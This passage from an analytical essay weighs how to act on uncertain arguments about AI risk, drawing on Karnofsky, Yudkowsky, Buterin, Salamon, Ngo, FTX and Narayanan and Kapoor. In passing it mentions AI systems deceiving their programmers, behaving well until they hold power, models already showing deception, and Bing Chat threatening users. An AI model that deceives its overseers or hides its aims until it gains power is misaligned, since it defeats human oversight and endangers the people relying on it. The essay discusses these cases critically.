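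A 1% chance that the action is an unusual one removes nearly the whole discount if the estimate is good, but makes little difference if the estimate is very rough. So someone with a strange but well-supported argument can answer Karnofsky by showing that extreme values are more common than he assumes. That reply mostly doesn't work for a strange and shaky argument, unless values even more extreme than these are fairly common.

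The reply argues that they may be. It cites Anna Salamon, who later proposed the rule of thumb against letting companies build dangerous AI. She estimated that research on AI risk would save eight lives per dollar. International aid saved a life for about $1,000. If the research either saves as many lives as Salamon estimated or saves none, it needs only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success to match international aid. But this comparison leaves out the chance that the work does harm, which is reasonable for tracking asteroids but not for projects that might speed up an AI race.

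Karnofsky suggested that his conclusion holds when the chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. Big claims deserve suspicion if an impact ten times larger is a hundred times less likely, but if it is only five times less likely, the biggest possibilities dominate the average. Nobody has measured which is true of attempts to influence the far future. In a comment on *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Karnofsky agreed that his adjustment doesn't by itself defeat the case for work on existential risk. He said that a vast possible gain neither disqualifies a project nor shows that it is a good one.

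His later attempt to formalise cluster thinking had a related problem. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky, 2014) treats common sense, past experience and explicit calculation as separate models and gives the less certain ones less weight. Beckstead tried the formula on two models, one putting an action's value at 1,000, give or take 10, and the other at 10,000, give or take 100. The combined answer is 1,089, which is practically impossible under either model. Karnofsky also added a note that his worked example uses medians, because priors with many extreme values give unrealistically high means. But expected value is a mean, and people who worry about existential risk argue that rare, enormous outcomes should count. The mathematics supports distrusting rough estimates, but it doesn't show how much to distrust them when the stakes are extreme.

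### Whether anyone has common sense about AI

Critics of this view doubt that there is any common sense about AI to defer to. People have reliable instincts about drunkenness, investment schemes and strangers who ask for money, because they or others have seen how such things turn out. According to the 2013 reply, experts disagreed about how soon AI might become dangerous, what could be done, and whether there was a problem at all. They still disagree widely, although the surveys of AI researchers show that serious concern is no longer eccentric. Someone following Beckstead's advice should therefore take the danger seriously today, but would probably have ignored it in 2007.

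People who rely on common sense can be slow to notice a new risk. Dario Amodei wrote out the mathematics for Karnofsky's 2011 essay and defended its approach in the comments, where he said the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war. He thought most people could best address future threats by helping to keep society politically, economically and socially healthy, and that common sense and rough calculation both supported this. Ten years later he co-founded Anthropic to work on the dangers of AI. Supporters of common sense can reply that he rightly changed his mind as the evidence changed, but others may do so too late.

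The cap on uncertain arguments can also lead people to overlook what matters most. Robert Wiblin, commenting on the 2014 essay, imagined a charity that already has the highest possible score for importance because it helps people leave Earth. Scientists then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The charity's score can't rise, so the discovery doesn't change the decision. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than explicit calculation but that its failures come where the stakes are highest. Karnofsky disagreed and pointed to cases like the drunk person's, where the uncapped calculation leads to a clearly foolish choice.

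Beckstead gave a sharper example of the problem. If the only objections to an action are that it would be rude, that it would break company policy, and that an uncertain argument suggests it might cause a nuclear meltdown, the uncertain argument should outweigh the other two. For AI, an evenly applied cap on the weight of such arguments would weaken both the warning that AI may kill everyone and the clever plan for building it safely. Most people don't apply the cap evenly. They will cancel a flight because of a vague report of engine trouble, but they wouldn't board a suspect plane because of an equally vague report that they could fix the engine in the air. By common sense, they would therefore discount the plan more than the warning, as long as little is lost by refraining. People who expect AI to cure diseases or save billions of lives would say that refraining loses a lot.

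### Choosing what to count

A person who weighs many perspectives can choose which ones to include. Someone who wants to join an AI company might count the respected scientists who work there, the good record of market competition and the benefits of earlier technologies. A friend who wants to stop them might count the scientists who resigned, the record of arms races and the harm done by tobacco firms. Each list looks like balanced judgement, and neither person has to show a calculation that the other could challenge.

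Helen Toner made a similar point in the comments on the 2014 essay. A person who holds many unstated reasons behaves much like someone who is rationalising, because both answer a refuted argument by producing another. Karnofsky conceded that he often mistakes one for the other. Beckstead worried about doing it himself, and suggested that a cluster thinker who loses one argument should re-examine the rest. His safeguard for choosing whose opinion to trust is to fix the criteria before seeing the answer. That helps, but there are many reasonable criteria to choose from. AI researchers, successful executives and national security officials all meet widely accepted criteria for trustworthiness, and they may give different advice about a race with China.

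### Putting every perspective into one model

The most direct reply to Karnofsky, which the philosopher Toby Ord made in 2011, is that a good explicit model could include everything Karnofsky wants to weigh. Ord agreed that people should pull rough estimates towards a prior, much as they would expect someone who scores 150 on one IQ test to score somewhat lower on the next. In his view, this adjustment is part of calculating expected value correctly. An analyst could add to the model the record of similar plans, the opinion of experts and the chance of having missed something, and then follow the result.

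Amodei accepted this in principle but thought it missed the point. He compared it to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. Nobody can do the calculation, and a crude attempt would mislead people because precise figures make the doubts behind them easy to forget. Rules of thumb, such as the idea that social stability is good, may come closer to the right answer than a formula based on guesses. The drunk person has the same difficulty, because a perfect model of the decision would include the effect of drink on their judgement, and they would have to build that model while drunk.

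Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on the 2014 essay, suggested that when several models give very different answers, people should go back and look for the assumption that divides them. If a founder's calculation favours building AI but nearly every other perspective opposes it, the founder would usually find that the calculation depends on one premise, such as the claim that a more reckless company will otherwise build it first. The founder could then ask people outside the company about that premise before hiring anyone or training a model.

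## The case for letting arguments shape beliefs while fixed rules limit actions

A founder who consults outsiders may still come away convinced that building AI is right. On the third view, the founder may believe this, or any other strange conclusion the evidence seems to support, but must not lie, steal, seize power or hurt anyone because of it. People who hold this view distrust the step from belief to action because the person deciding whether to make an exception to a rule is usually the one who would gain from breaking it.

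Cluster thinkers protect themselves from a strange argument by giving it less weight. A fixed rule still limits what someone does even if the argument fully convinces them. For example, someone can be nearly certain that AI will kill everyone and still refuse to forge a document that would help prove it.

### Judging one's own exceptions

Although Yudkowsky argues strongly against deferring to respectable opinion, he made the case for such rules in two essays from October 2008. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that people evolved to seek power for sincere, unselfish reasons and then use it for themselves, because ancestors who did so left more descendants. In his example, a young revolutionary sincerely believes that the rulers are corrupt and that he would govern better, but once in power he behaves much as they did, though he never planned to.

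Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, a person's feeling that everyone would benefit if they took charge is poor evidence that it's true. He therefore proposes a rule that sounds absurd: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He words it this way because if the rule covered only cases where cheating merely seems beneficial, people would reply that in their case it really is.

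Yudkowsky still thinks that results make actions right or wrong. Someone who cares about results would adopt the rule after learning that their judgement is biased. Commenters recognised the idea from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought an unbiased "archangel" could calculate what to do in every case, while ordinary people do better with simple principles. Yudkowsky adds that creatures with the opposite bias would need the opposite rule. If they always exaggerated the harm they did to others, they might refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

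One commenter wanted Yudkowsky to define corruption and check whether powerful people are more corrupt than everyone else. The evolutionary story is a guess, but the case for the rule requires only that people tend to err in their own favour, which is also why judges don't hear cases about themselves.

Even a modest bias can make case-by-case judgement worse than a fixed rule. Suppose, as a rough example, that a person meets 1,000 situations in which fraud might do some good, and that it would do more good than harm in 10 of them. The person recognises 9 of those 10, but wishful thinking also makes fraud look right in 99 of the other 990. Fraud then seems right in 108 cases and is right in only 9 of them, or about 8%. Someone who always refuses gives up 9 beneficial frauds and avoids 99 harmful ones. Refusing is the better policy unless the average benefit of those 9 is more than 11 times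 the average harm of the 99.

People who worry about extinction can answer that their exception to the rules is worth far more than that, because it might save everyone. But the wishful thinking that makes a fraud look right can also make its benefits look enormous, and a plan powerful enough to save humanity can often do harm on the same scale.

In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky gives a second reason for fixed rules. Some kinds of action occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered, so even an unbiased person underestimates how bad they are. A liar, for example, has to guard the lie against every fact that might expose it, often by telling more lies. People had told Yudkowsky to lie about the future of AI to win more support, and he thought they had no idea of the risks.

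Yudkowsky argues that a careful person still shouldn't rob the bank, even if robbing it comes out ahead after they include the bias and the hidden risks in the calculation. The same unreliable mind would be doing the corrected calculation, much as Karnofsky's drunk person would be choosing their own correction for drink. Yudkowsky has also noticed that people who believe they have outgrown their ethics nearly always argue for fewer restrictions. If they were only correcting mistakes in what their parents taught them, some of the corrections should make their ethics stricter, as his own did.

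Rules can also create opportunities that wouldn't exist without them. LessWrong's *Ethical injunction*, a reference entry on an online forum about reasoning and AI, gives the example of a priest who hears someone confess to planning a murder. The person confessed only because priests keep secrets. Breaking that secrecy looks clearly right in the single case, but if priests made exceptions for murder, future murderers would stay silent and nobody would learn of their plans. Similarly, an AI company that promises to protect staff who report safety problems might gain by punishing one troublesome employee, but it would then hear much less from the rest.

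Yudkowsky doesn't treat every rule as absolute. During the Second World War, the Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid hid on a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's atomic programme. The watchman found him, thought he was fleeing the Gestapo, and agreed to keep quiet. Haukelid considered warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission, and only shook his hand. The ferry sank, killing eighteen people. Yudkowsky thinks Germany probably wouldn't have built a bomb even without the sabotage, yet he "can't say a word against" the decision. His example shows how hard exceptions are to judge, since even a man with an unusually good reason to break the rule may have gained little by it.

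Yudkowsky was less worried about machines. In 2008 he thought a well-designed AI could safely weigh one life against five, because the tendency to be corrupted by power is a biological adaptation that wouldn't appear in software by itself. Commenters replied that competition between AI systems might favour selfish ones, much as evolution did among people. Yudkowsky did want a fixed rule for an AI whose goals were still unfinished. If it concluded that it ought to deceive its programmers, it should shut down without reconsidering, because the conclusion would more likely result from a fault than be correct. Similarly, under Anthropic's current constitution, Claude is meant to keep to a few absolute limits even when it finds an argument for crossing them persuasive.

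### A test for arguments that could justify anything

Rules against lying and theft don't settle whether to take a job at an AI company, which is legal and need not involve deception. For choices like that, people need a way to tell when their own reasoning has become too convenient. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a test in *Galaxy brain resistance* in November 2025. He asks how hard it would be to misuse a style of argument to defend something a person had already decided on for other reasons. A style of argument that could defend anything supports no particular conclusion, just as a scientific theory compatible with every possible observation predicts nothing.

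Buterin takes his examples from AI, effective altruism and cryptocurrency. One is the argument that a technology is inevitable, so a company may as well build it. Almost anyone who sells something harmful can say that a competitor would sell it if they didn't. The argument is also partly self-fulfilling, because a technology comes sooner if every capable company decides that it can't be stopped. A company that relies on this argument should at least be able to estimate how long the technology would take without its help.

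Appeals to long-term benefit are similarly easy to abuse. A large enough promised benefit can outweigh any present harm, and if the benefit is far enough away, nobody can check the promise for decades. Distant benefits can be real, but someone who relies on them needs evidence from nearer the present, such as a record of similar efforts that worked.

The case for seeking power has a different weakness, which is that outsiders can't judge people's motives by watching their careers. People who want influence over AI to protect the public and people who want it for its own sake will both raise money, make allies and gain office, and they will act differently only once they use that influence. If Yudkowsky is right about corrupted hardware, they may not know their own motives either.

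An employee who disapproves of a company may claim to do more good by staying. This may be true, since insiders can sometimes stop bad decisions. But worse behaviour by the company makes a conscientious employee seem more necessary, so the employee can make the same claim however badly the company behaves, and the argument can't be used to decide when to leave.

An argument can fail Buterin's test and still have a true conclusion. Carlsmith may be right that his work at Anthropic does more good than harm. The test shows only that he needs evidence that would look different if he were wrong. An employee could write down which safety measures they expect to win within a year, and leave if the company adopts none of them. Campaigners for a halt should apply the test to themselves too, because people could use the claim that AI might kill everyone to defend almost any degree of surveillance or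 government control.

Buterin's first remedy is to keep to firm principles, however slick the reasoning against them. His second is to avoid incentives that distort reasoning. Both lead to his advice that aspiring safety researchers shouldn't work for a company that speeds up progress towards the most capable, fully autonomous AI.

The second remedy may be more useful than it sounds, because incentives can change people's beliefs as well as their actions. In the discussion under *What just happened?*, one researcher argues that few people knowingly accept money to make a catastrophe more likely. Instead, the researcher says, people's beliefs slowly shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, and intelligent people just produce better justifications. A rule against doing what one believes to be wrong won't stop somebody who no longer believes the job is wrong.

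But nobody can avoid every incentive. Campaigners can gain donations and attention from alarming claims, and researchers who refuse to work at the leading companies give up some knowledge of what those companies are building. Buterin's advice reduces one kind of distortion, but people who follow it still have to watch for others.

### Rules that other people can rely on

Yudkowsky and Buterin mostly want to protect people from their own clever arguments, while Salamon is more interested in what rules do for everyone else. In *Ethical Design Patterns*, she compares ethics to writing a large computer program. If every part of a program can affect every other part, no programmer can predict what a change will do. Programmers therefore use design patterns, standard ways of arranging code that keep the whole simple enough to understand. She thinks that calculating the effects of each action on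 a large society is similarly hopeless, but that traditions such as honesty and property rights make some effects predictable.

Her example is an official who wants to found a postal service that will keep delivering mail well for many years. The official can't foresee every decision the staff will face, but can choose a simple purpose that everyone understands, promote people for good work, make deliveries easy to measure, and protect whistleblowers. Many people can then see which parts of the service are failing, and the service can survive a few incompetent or dishonest employees. Without such rules, managers would be more likely to expand their own power at the expense of the mail.

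Salamon thinks people revise old ethical rules when they dislike the results, and sometimes invent new ones. For example, Mothers Against Drunk Driving, an American campaign group, helped turn drunk driving from a personal habit into something friends felt entitled to prevent. Part of its success came from the phrase "designated driver", because people who agreed that nobody should drive drunk still needed a way to get home.

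She calls this kind of addition a bridging rule. It settles conflicts between two good rules in a way that people who care about either one can accept. Jewish law, for example, allows people to break the Sabbath to save a life. The exception has a clear boundary and leaves respect for the Sabbath intact.

Her 10% rule against building AI that may kill everyone has no such bridge yet. It faces the fears of government tyranny and lost benefits, and it also conflicts with the beliefs that people should support progress, that nobody should try to control the whole future, and that people should get to know an unfamiliar kind of mind before deciding to fear it.

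A supporter could say that survival matters more than all of these and override them. Salamon thinks this might occasionally be the best course but has several drawbacks. People who fear tyranny would fight the safety movement and confuse the discussion of its evidence. Supporters who share that fear would work with less energy and less care. Politicians who want more power for other reasons could use AI safety as an excuse, and campaigners could mistake them for allies.

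She doesn't say how to close this gap. One option could be a law that covers only the largest AI projects, lets companies appeal to a court, and expires unless legislators renew it. People who fear tyranny might accept such a law more readily than a general power to control computing, though it would be easier to evade.

The computer scientist Wei Dai doubts that better rules would bring agreement much sooner. In his comment on the essay, he points out that countries acted against cigarettes, leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals only after these had done a great deal of visible damage, though scientists had warned about them earlier. The consensus against drunk driving also formed only after accident statistics made the danger undeniable. He blames the usual diversity of opinion, the lack of undeniable evidence, and the difficulty democracies have in acting when a few companies profit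 from harm spread thinly over everyone else. If AI follows the same pattern, the damage that finally persuades people might be too great to repair.

Salamon conceded that she shouldn't have expected consensus. She still thought AI was different, because her rule conflicts with other ethical rules in ways that protecting the ozone layer didn't. Another commenter replied that her rule would have helped people respond faster to the earlier hazards if they had already accepted it.

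Salamon's own example of handwashing suggests that visible damage isn't always enough either. In the 1840s the Viennese doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that if doctors washed their hands in a chlorinated solution, they could greatly reduce the death rate among women giving birth, which was about 7%. The effect was easy to test, but his hospital dismissed him. Salamon thinks his colleagues lacked a way to admit that respected doctors had been killing patients without concluding that those doctors were murderers. Gustav Michaelis, one of the few who accepted the finding, later killed himself out of guilt. Dai is probably right that clear evidence matters most, but people also need some tolerable way to act on it, especially when those responsible for the harm are their friends.

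### Choosing as if for many people

Ngo proposes norms for people who already work on AI safety. He distrusts arguments that a seemingly harmful action will help "on the margin", meaning given what everyone else is doing. In *What just happened?* he compares these arguments to an investor's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. Other investors have the same plan, and each one who joins makes the bubble bigger. His history of the AI companies is largely about safety researchers who reasoned this way.

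Ngo's first norm is to choose as if deciding for a much larger group. Suppose an engineer calculates that joining an AI company will speed up its work by only a tiny amount. If 500 engineers join on the same reasoning, together they make up a whole workforce. Ngo points out that others may copy a person's choice, or reach it independently by similar reasoning. Someone following this norm would be less likely to join an unethical organisation to reduce the harm it does, or to justify a race on the grounds that their own side is good. Ngo accepts that the norm is a crude guide for people in unusual positions.

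The second norm is for people to state publicly which beliefs their decision depends on, then say so if those beliefs turn out to be wrong or their reasons change. He prefers statements from individuals, because nobody feels responsible for what a group has said. He thinks if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance AI capabilities, Anthropic's employees could have responded properly when the company began to do so. This norm also fixes much of the weakness in "doing more from within", because the employee commits in advance to a point at which the argument fails.

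Ngo's third norm is to be willing to move away from money, prestige or power. MIRI, for example, decided to keep its research private by default in case it helped others build dangerous systems. An independent researcher known as Janus understood that language models do better when prompted to reason step by step, more than a year before this became common knowledge. As Ngo understands it, she didn't publicise the technique widely because she was concerned about speeding up AI.

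The researcher who warned about shifting beliefs also pointed out that nobody gets credit for such restraint. In early 2023 his group, ACS, discussed similar ways to make language models more capable and published none of them. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's examples of integrity, became influential after he left OpenAI and criticised it. Had he been more cautious still, he would never have joined, and few people would have heard of him. Another commenter replied that he would rather avoid dying than earn what would probably be ten times as much by making AI more capable.

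Both may be right, since a minority of people can turn down money and influence for years. Ngo says he is mainly trying to improve the conduct of a few leaders, whose example makes it easier for others to behave well. Outsiders still have trouble recognising who deserves to be followed, because they can't tell someone who keeps a dangerous discovery secret from someone who never made one.

### What FTX does and doesn't prove

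The most common cautionary example of acting on large calculations is the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known example of "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate the money. FTX failed when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and it couldn't pay them, because billions of dollars had gone to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

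Within days of FTX's collapse, posts on an effective altruism forum were linking to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on ends and means, in which he says he doesn't go around "stealing from banks to fund my altruistic projects". Bankman-Fried's conduct clearly resembles that example, but it differed from what his philosophy recommended.

Bankman-Fried's philosophy implied enormous gambles. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, with some caveats, and defended playing repeatedly. The expected value grows by 2% each round, so after ten rounds it is about 1.22 times its starting level, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

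That reasoning doesn't require theft. Someone who cared only about results could easily have concluded that taking customers' money was wrong, because it hurt depositors and damaged every cause he supported. It is also unclear whether altruism motivated him. When the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him after the collapse whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, he agreed, but added that this wasn't all of it. He may have persuaded himself that the cause justified the fraud, or he may have been an ordinary fraudster who told an attractive story.

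Ngo concludes only that altruism and integrity are very different and that large donations are poor evidence that someone can be trusted. This conclusion holds whatever Bankman-Fried's motives were. FTX is weaker evidence that people should adopt private rules, because exchanges were already supposed to leave customers' deposits alone and he used them anyway. Private rules restrain only people who intend to keep them. For everyone else, Salamon's postal service is a better model because it relies on measurements and whistleblowers as well as good character.

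Salamon lists "earning to give" among her examples of well-made ethical ideas because it helped people in finance see how their work could do good. The FTX case suggests that the idea needed to be tied to the older rule about how people may earn the money.

Building dangerous AI resembles Cowen's game more than the fraud. A company can take the gamble legally, with its own investors' money, and be honest about the odds, so rules against lying and stealing wouldn't stop it. Only a rule against imposing such risks on other people would stop it, and people agree least on that rule.

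### When rules conflict or excuse inaction

Ngo's norms can conflict, since he wants people to be open about their reasoning but also praises researchers who kept discoveries to themselves. This conflict isn't too serious, because staying silent differs from lying, and a researcher can say that they are withholding something and why. Rules that only forbid things rarely contradict each other, since a person can usually obey all of them by doing nothing. Promises create harder cases. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement and then finds evidence of serious danger must either break the agreement or leave the public exposed to the danger. Laws that protect whistleblowers are a bridging rule for this situation.

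If doing nothing satisfies every rule, though, people might use the rules as an excuse for failing to prevent a catastrophe. A commenter on *Ethical Injunctions* had a related worry, that scrupulous people who follow a rule may lose to unscrupulous people who don't, leaving the latter in charge. He suggested that nobody can use a rule that brings about its own defeat.

Defenders reply that the prohibitions still leave many options. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can do research, give evidence to legislators, resign, organise a campaign or start a rival institution without deceiving or hurting anyone. Yudkowsky complains that people who decide they must break a rule have rarely looked two or three times for an alternative. The fear of losing to less scrupulous rivals also does badly on Buterin's test, because any competitor can use it to excuse any shortcut. That fear is sometimes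 justified, though, and when only one side keeps a rule, it may take a treaty or a law to bind both.

The advice to "have principles" also leaves open which principles to have. Another commenter pointed out that someone raised never to question their noble leader could protect that rule from argument as firmly as a rule against murder. A company's staff might likewise treat "never let a reckless rival get ahead" as sacred, and then no evidence about the race would persuade them to slow down.

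Yudkowsky's mirror-image creatures suggest a partial answer, which is to check the direction of the bias. Firm rules are most useful when they forbid something that would benefit the people who follow or teach them. A ban on cheating to gain power meets this standard, but a ban on questioning the leader fails because it serves the leader. The rule about reckless rivals also fails, since it has the staff do what already brings them money and prestige. Buterin's advice against working for the leading companies meets the standard for a researcher with an offer from one of them, but someone who would never get an offer gives up nothing by following it.

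Fixed rules work best when they are old and clear, like those against fraud and violence, and politics has fewer rules of this kind. A campaigner who tells voters that most experts give AI more than a 10% chance of killing everyone is overstating the surveys, but may sincerely believe the claim. A rule against lying doesn't cover sincere mistakes, and the campaigner has little reason to look for this one, so someone else who can check the figures will probably have to correct it.

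## The case for basing public policy on evidence that outsiders can check

A private person can act on an argument that few others accept, as long as they are mostly risking their own time and money. Karnofsky didn't have to convince the public before his organisation paid for research on AI. But a government that forbids people to build or share an AI model forces its conclusion on people who reject the argument. On the fourth view, the government owes those people reasons they can examine, such as measurements, records of past harm, or a theory that other scientists can test.

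### What a government owes people who disagree

Political philosophers call this requirement public justification. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply it to AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A policymaker who restricts people's choices because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to them, whereas someone who publishes odds for a horse race need not, because people can ignore the odds.

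Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a ban on open models (models that anyone can download and run). Researchers and small companies would lose a useful tool to prevent a catastrophe that many of them don't expect. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to governments using forecasts of catastrophe, not to companies and other private decision-makers doing so.

The principle doesn't settle who has to justify themselves first. A company that builds something it thinks may kill everyone is also imposing its conclusion on people who reject it, which was Coxon's complaint. In medicine, a company must show that a new drug is safe enough before selling it, and regulators needn't prove that the drug will kill anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI, which makes sense if building AI is an ordinary freedom, but much less sense if it puts strangers in danger.

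### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for forecasts of extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to take the outside view, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. The method becomes less reliable as events become more unusual, but it can still help estimate the chance of an event like a country leaving the euro, which resembles other broken agreements. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it.

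Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Researchers have attempted something similar for AI by assuming that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is far less secure than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address whether people could control such a system.

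The last way is to trust the forecaster's judgement, but forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least a hundred times a low estimate from the specialist forecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, which might otherwise show whom to believe, can't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters judging events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so their forecasts differ on only 1% of events. Under logarithmic scoring, their scores on those events differ by roughly a hundredth of a point, which makes the gap between their average scores around 1/10,000 of a point. It takes about 10,000²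 forecasts, or a hundred million, to shrink the random noise to that size. With the Brier score, which measures the squared error of each forecast, it takes about a trillion.

Those figures assume that the two forecasters judge different events. If they judge the same ones, their scores are identical on 99% of them and most of the noise cancels out. About 100,000 events would then be enough, and only the thousand or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. So people can measure skill at judging rare events, but only with a great many of them. Nobody has a thousand past questions that resemble extinction by AI, and someone who is good at judging rare floods or bank failures may not be good at judging the risk from AI.

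Such exaggeration matters because, with billions of lives at risk, even a 1% chance of catastrophe could seem to justify halting AI development, while a one-in-a-million chance might not. People also interpret the same estimate very differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate was about a thousand times lower.

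### Risks that may turn out to be zero

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They call a risk "speculative" if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled whether it was on course to hit. Nuclear war isn't speculative by this definition, because more observations are unlikely to show whether one will happen.

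Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, the most speculative risk. They doubt that anyone would give such a system enough power to cause a disaster. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This argument is much weaker for a system that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect that better AI will also help people detect it.

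They don't think a compromise between the two camps would work, because a defence against one danger can make another worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate wealth and power. Spreading AI widely has the opposite effects. They would rather have governments choose policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

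*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says a policy needs an especially strong justification if it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens people who wouldn't be responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these conditions a policy meets, the stronger the case for it must be. An emergency order against releasing a model would meet all three, while a law that makes companies report accidents would meet few or none. This test is more useful than asking whether any reasonable person could object, since someone reasonable objects to almost every law.

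They use encryption as an example of the harm precaution can do. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Officials and courts later undid the restrictions, and encryption came to protect online banking and shopping. But nobody thought encryption might kill everyone, so the government risked much less by relaxing those rules than it might by leaving AI alone.

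### Uncertainty on both sides

A reader who commented on the 2024 essay pointed out that uncertainty about existential risk also applies to the essay's own claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase that risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know whether a restriction would raise or lower it. The reader also asked why they want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but don't also require that those policies help if the risk is high.

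This is a good reply to their prediction about restrictions, but it doesn't answer their argument about legitimacy, under which the government would still have to explain itself. They are more careful in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they say that the effects of every policy, including inaction, are uncertain in both direction and size.

An employee of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, has defended using probabilities even for events without precedent. People who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, the employee argues, but they use words like "negligible", which readers interpret in different ways. Numbers make it easier to see who keeps getting things wrong. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised this to 70% by 11 February 2022, two days after one news outlet ran an article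 saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. Forecasters of extinction can't build a record like that, though they can be judged on nearer events, such as how fast AI improves.

Stating probabilities as numbers can also expose muddled thinking. In one of the employee's examples, someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. They also give a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000. Carlsmith's point about predictable changes of mind applies here too. A 1% chance of coming to believe 1 in 1,000 means that their estimate today should be at least 1 in 100,000, ten times what they said. Nobody could have caught that mistake if they had just called extinction "very unlikely". This kind of check only finds inconsistencies, and a consistent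 set of estimates can still be badly wrong.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within about ten years, objects to the word "speculative." In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it argues that nuclear war and AI catastrophe differ only in degree. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, and two skilled groups' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one once differed by a factor of ten. Someone who knew the future would put the probability of either danger at 0% or 100%, but everyone else must estimate it from incomplete evidence.

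The AI Futures Project also thinks that ranking speculative risks low would be a mistake even if "speculative" were a meaningful category of risk. In early March 2020, Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extended the growth curve and expected a pandemic. Others noted that this required unproven assumptions, such as equally fast spread outside China, and that most alarming predictions fail. The second group followed a rule that usually works, but this time it was wrong and the stakes were high. The AI Futures Project accepts that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, but it objects to treating great uncertainty about a danger as evidence of safety.

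Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly tell governments to ignore speculative risks, and their asteroid example suggests that governments shouldn't. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 until they knew whether it would hit, even though its true chance of impact might have been zero. If a risk is speculative in this sense, a government has a good reason to pay for research, and reducing uncertainty is one of the main goals that the Knight First Amendment Institute essay sets for policy. People still disagree about how to act if the research can't give an answer in time.

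The AI Futures Project also accuses the pair of applying their standard unevenly. The pair worry that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either. A law against biased AI also limits freedom because of contested beliefs. A legal review on Jotwell notes that the pair argue only against aggressive AI safety laws, not against laws on present harms such as deepfakes. That answers part of the charge, because anyone can examine a deepfake, but it is much harder to show that AI has caused a general decline in trust.

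### How a demand for evidence can cause delay

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill in 2024, he said that the state's approach to regulating AI must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies to address it.

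*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that too high a standard of evidence can keep the evidence from ever appearing. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, so outside researchers couldn't learn much from the failure. A government that won't require disclosure until it has seen proof of danger may wait indefinitely if that proof is in a company's files.

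Companies also have a reason not to create such files. Lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a possible defect may help the other side in a lawsuit. A firm that investigates a danger and records what it finds can therefore end up in a worse legal position than one that never looked.

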